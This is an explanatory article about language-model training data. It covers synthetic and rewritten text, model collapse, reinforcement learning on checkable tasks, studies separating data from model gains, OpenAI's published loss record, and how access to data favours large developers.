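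A paraphrase adds little new information, but a model seems to learn a fact better from several wordings than from one wording repeated. Moonshot AI tested this while developing Kimi K2. A model trained for ten epochs on encyclopedia text correctly answered 23.8 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a quiz of obscure facts. When the training was instead one epoch on ten rewrites of the same text, the score was 28.9 percent.

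Rewriting can also make usable some badly written web pages that a filter would discard. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, an English dataset made from Common Crawl, has 4.4 trillion tokens of original text. Models added another 1.9 trillion, or 43 percent, by rewriting or summarising pages.

### Wholly synthetic text

A model can also write new textbook passages, exercises and dialogues. Microsoft used such text for 40 percent of the training tokens of Phi-4, a 2024 model with 14 billion parameters. The synthetic text had only about 290 billion distinct tokens, so Microsoft trained the model on it nearly 14 times. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote much of this text, often starting from a passage from a web page or book.

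Phi-4 did better than GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. But it scored only 3 percent on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 39 percent for GPT-4o. A small model can't store many facts, which explains some of the gap. The results still suggest synthetic text is better at teaching methods than facts.

The supply of synthetic text is practically unlimited. Interconnects' *We aren't running out of training data*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, puts it at 1 trillion new tokens a day. In a year, that would exceed the effective stock of public text, which is 300 trillion tokens. Generating synthetic text also takes little computation compared with training a model. At two operations per active parameter for each token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could write a trillion tokens with about 1 percent of the computation used to train it.

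Synthetic text is limited in what it can cover. A model can explain a theorem in a new way or work through a thousand variations of an exercise, but it can't report an event that wasn't in any text it was given.

### Model collapse

Training on machine-written text can also make models worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they called model collapse, in Nature in 2024. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a new dataset of the same size. They then trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

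Unusual material disappears first, for a reason that a simple model makes clear. Suppose that a dataset consists of n numbers from a bell curve. Each generation estimates the curve's mean and variance from those numbers, then draws n new numbers from the estimated curve. A small sample tends to miss extreme values, so the simplest estimate of the variance is too low by a factor of 1 − 1/n on average. After t generations,

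expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With 100 numbers per generation, only 37 percent of the variance remains after 100 generations.

The collapse was severe because each generation threw away the original text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 percent of it, performance fell only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead added each generation's output to everything that came before. They worked out the effect for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If new data replaces old data, the error after t generations is t times the error of the first. If the data accumulates, the error is at most

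first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

This sum never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original in the first case and about 1.5 times in the second.

The same pattern appeared in small language models, whose loss rose when model-generated text replaced the original data and stayed level when it was added to that data. The original data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data but doesn't test whether human authorship matters.

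Accumulation is the more realistic assumption, because old crawls remain available and developers choose what to train on. They can also check synthetic text and discard the bad parts, which neither experiment did. But avoiding collapse doesn't make the extra text useful. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) showed in a theoretical model that when even a small fixed share of the data is synthetic, enlarging the dataset can eventually stop reducing the error.

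### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and getting a score. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's answer with the correct one, and for a coding task, it runs tests on the model's code. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the tokens in successful attempts.

One common method has the model attempt each task several times and weights each attempt by

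advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts succeed, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and a task stops being useful once the model has mastered it. DePue warns that developers are quickly running out of hard tasks and already rely on experts to write many of them.

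DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone, without human solutions to imitate, could raise its R1-Zero model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 71 percent. Microsoft (2026) reports that the mathematics and coding scores of its MAI-Thinking-1 kept rising over many thousands of training steps. The rise was roughly log-linear, meaning that each equal gain required multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor.

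OpenAI's models also show the effect. GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, a speedup that roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models.

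Progress was uneven. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because recent training had not focused on such conditions. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use its knowledge much better, but it is a poor way to supply missing facts. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, while an average web page contains about 7,000 bits.

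### How much past progress came from data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the contribution of better datasets from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model. They trained models using different combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, and scored them on ten benchmarks.

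They expressed the gains as compute efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a newer combination of data and model needs to match an older one. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient by 2025, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were largely independent, and adding them together explained 88 percent of the variance in scores. The combined gain is about 44-fold (12 × 3.7), and data accounts for two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

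The experiment was tiny; training Grok 4 took about 50 million times as many operations. The benchmarks were fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, and the scores were noisy. Patel and Han doubt that the result holds for large models, because a small model has much less capacity to spare for bad text. They also think model research was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment this small can't measure.

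The 12-fold gain in the experiment must come mostly from better selection and cleaning of text. By the compute-optimal rule, a training run of 10¹⁹ operations should use a model with about 290 million parameters and 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the dataset for 2019, already had about 9 billion tokens, so a run of that size would have had enough text in every year. The experiment therefore does not show that progress depends on finding more text.

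Developers can't keep improving a fixed body of text forever by selecting from it. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, but they write that if it adds little, the main source of progress in pretraining will stall. They have no particular evidence that it is stalling.

### OpenAI's loss record

A direct sign of a slowdown would be that a model's loss on unseen text stopped falling. Companies rarely publish this loss, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released it for the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor for a very large body of data and proposes that companies use loss as a shared measure of progress.

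OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code because models can memorise public text, which makes tests on it misleading. In *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, one of them calls the internal codebase their best test text because nobody outside the company has it.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. They fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's latest internal model, which had not been released.

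The loss is measured in natural logarithms, so a fall of 0.022 means a model assigns about 2 percent more probability to the correct next token on average, and a fall of 0.156 means 17 percent more. At the newer rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, more than it fell in the previous three years.

Under standard scaling laws, we would expect the opposite. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes a similar fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. For the loss to fall faster, computing power must grow faster, or the methods or data must improve.

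The record shows that a lack of text has not stopped pretraining from improving at the leading companies, which rules out the simplest version of the data-shortage argument. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, draws the same conclusion from it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published a curve showing that the loss of Anthropic's models is falling too.

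But the record is little evidence about public text. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what its models trained on, so the gains could come from web pages, licensed books or synthetic code. A model could also become much better at predicting code while barely improving on news or conversation. Code is especially well suited to synthetic training data because developers can generate it in bulk and run it to see whether it works.

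There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024 and may not have corrected the figures for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress around that time and could make the earlier line look too flat. But a change in 2024 can't explain a fall in 2026.

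A lower loss doesn't translate directly into ability either. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model that could never write the letter Z would have an infinite loss. Measured loss and ability have also moved differently in practice. Epoch AI's index of model ability began rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, but it didn't speed up again in 2026, when the loss fell faster. In December, METR offered a hypothesis as a possible explanation, that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

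### Why the loss was flat and then fell

Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2's loss was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which is almost three years older. GPT-4.5, a larger model released early in 2025, had a lower loss, so adding computing power still helped. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI had run out of useful text.

Developers had another reason to neglect pretraining. Epoch AI explains that their computing power was limited and reinforcement learning was producing large gains while using only a small part of it, so they expanded reinforcement learning instead. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than it used for GPT-4.5.

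gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks this delay also explains the sudden fall in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March, with the code name Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large pretraining runs, applied two years of accumulated improvements and used computing power that it had built up in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left enough time for another large run.

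Better methods could account for part of the fall. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the small AI developer Magic, reports matching the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation. Under the compute-optimal rule, a run of that size needs less than 1 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek used 33 trillion. Magic may not have followed the rule, but such gains would make the existing stock of text last longer.

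AI may also have accelerated the research itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research. OpenAI may simply have changed its training data. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one possible source of gains, and more code would lower the loss on this test.

The delayed scale-up best explains the timing because it accounts for both the flat years and the fall. If it is the main cause, the flat years were not due to a data shortage, but the recent pace can't last once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training computation. That would show how much of the fall came from larger runs, though it couldn't separate the effects of better data from those of better methods.

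### Whether data is still a limit

DePue accepts that public text is nearly used up, citing the same figure of 300 trillion tokens, and argues for collecting data on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. He expects spending on data to nearly double every year, from $7 billion now to more than $100 billion a year by 2030. His main reason is that data matters as much as computing power, so spending on the two should become comparable. This is a reason for developers to spend more on data, but only weak evidence that they will.

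His case for the value of such data is stronger. Much workplace knowledge exists only in company files or in people's heads, and better training cannot recover information that a model never receives. He attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to focused data collection. He also believes that models would be as good at accounting and legal advice as at programming if they had as much data on those subjects. But programming has automatic tests as well as plentiful text, so it is hard to tell which of the two made models good at it.

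A reader of his post objects that companies with valuable data have good reason not to share it, since a model trained on it would help their competitors. The reader suggests that models could instead learn on the job inside each company, without passing anything back to the developer.

Lambert argues that only open training data is running out. He points to synthetic text and licensing deals as other sources, which he notes are expensive per token. His view fits the evidence on closure, since a company with money can buy access to newspapers, forums and books that outsiders can no longer download. It also fits the continuing fall in loss at two companies with large private supplies of data. Nobody outside the companies knows how much their synthetic and licensed data contributes, so it's unclear whether those supplies can keep up.

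The argument that data remains a limit therefore depends more on particular kinds of knowledge than on the total number of tokens. Developers can keep generating mathematics and code and checking the results, but they have no comparable way to generate this year's court reporting or a conversation about how a new drug affects the people taking it.

### Who loses most from closure

The largest developers hold copies of pages that have since closed, and they can afford licences and legal risk. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of commissioning training sets with the revenue of ten organisations that train language models. The text would have cost eight of them more than 10 percent of a year's revenue, and three of them more than all of it. Actual licences cover far less text, but the richest buyers can still pay the fees most easily.

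A university group with $1 million could license 200 books, or 24 million tokens, at the HarperCollins price. Most academic researchers depend instead on Common Crawl and the datasets made from it, so they lose text whenever a publisher blocks that one crawler. They also use these datasets to study what models learn and which training text it comes from, which they can't do with a company's private collection.

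Open projects also have to publish their training data if they want others to check or repeat their work. Money alone doesn't solve this, because a licence to train on a newspaper's archive rarely includes permission to republish it. These projects can use openly licensed text, which is scarce, and synthetic text. They have also benefited from better filtering, since all the datasets that Patel and Han tested were public.

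Small companies can do a good deal with better methods. Magic estimates the cost of matching DeepSeek's base model at about $500,000, and the cost of a training run ten times larger at about $4 million. At the HarperCollins price, licensing 1,000 books would have cost more than the larger run.
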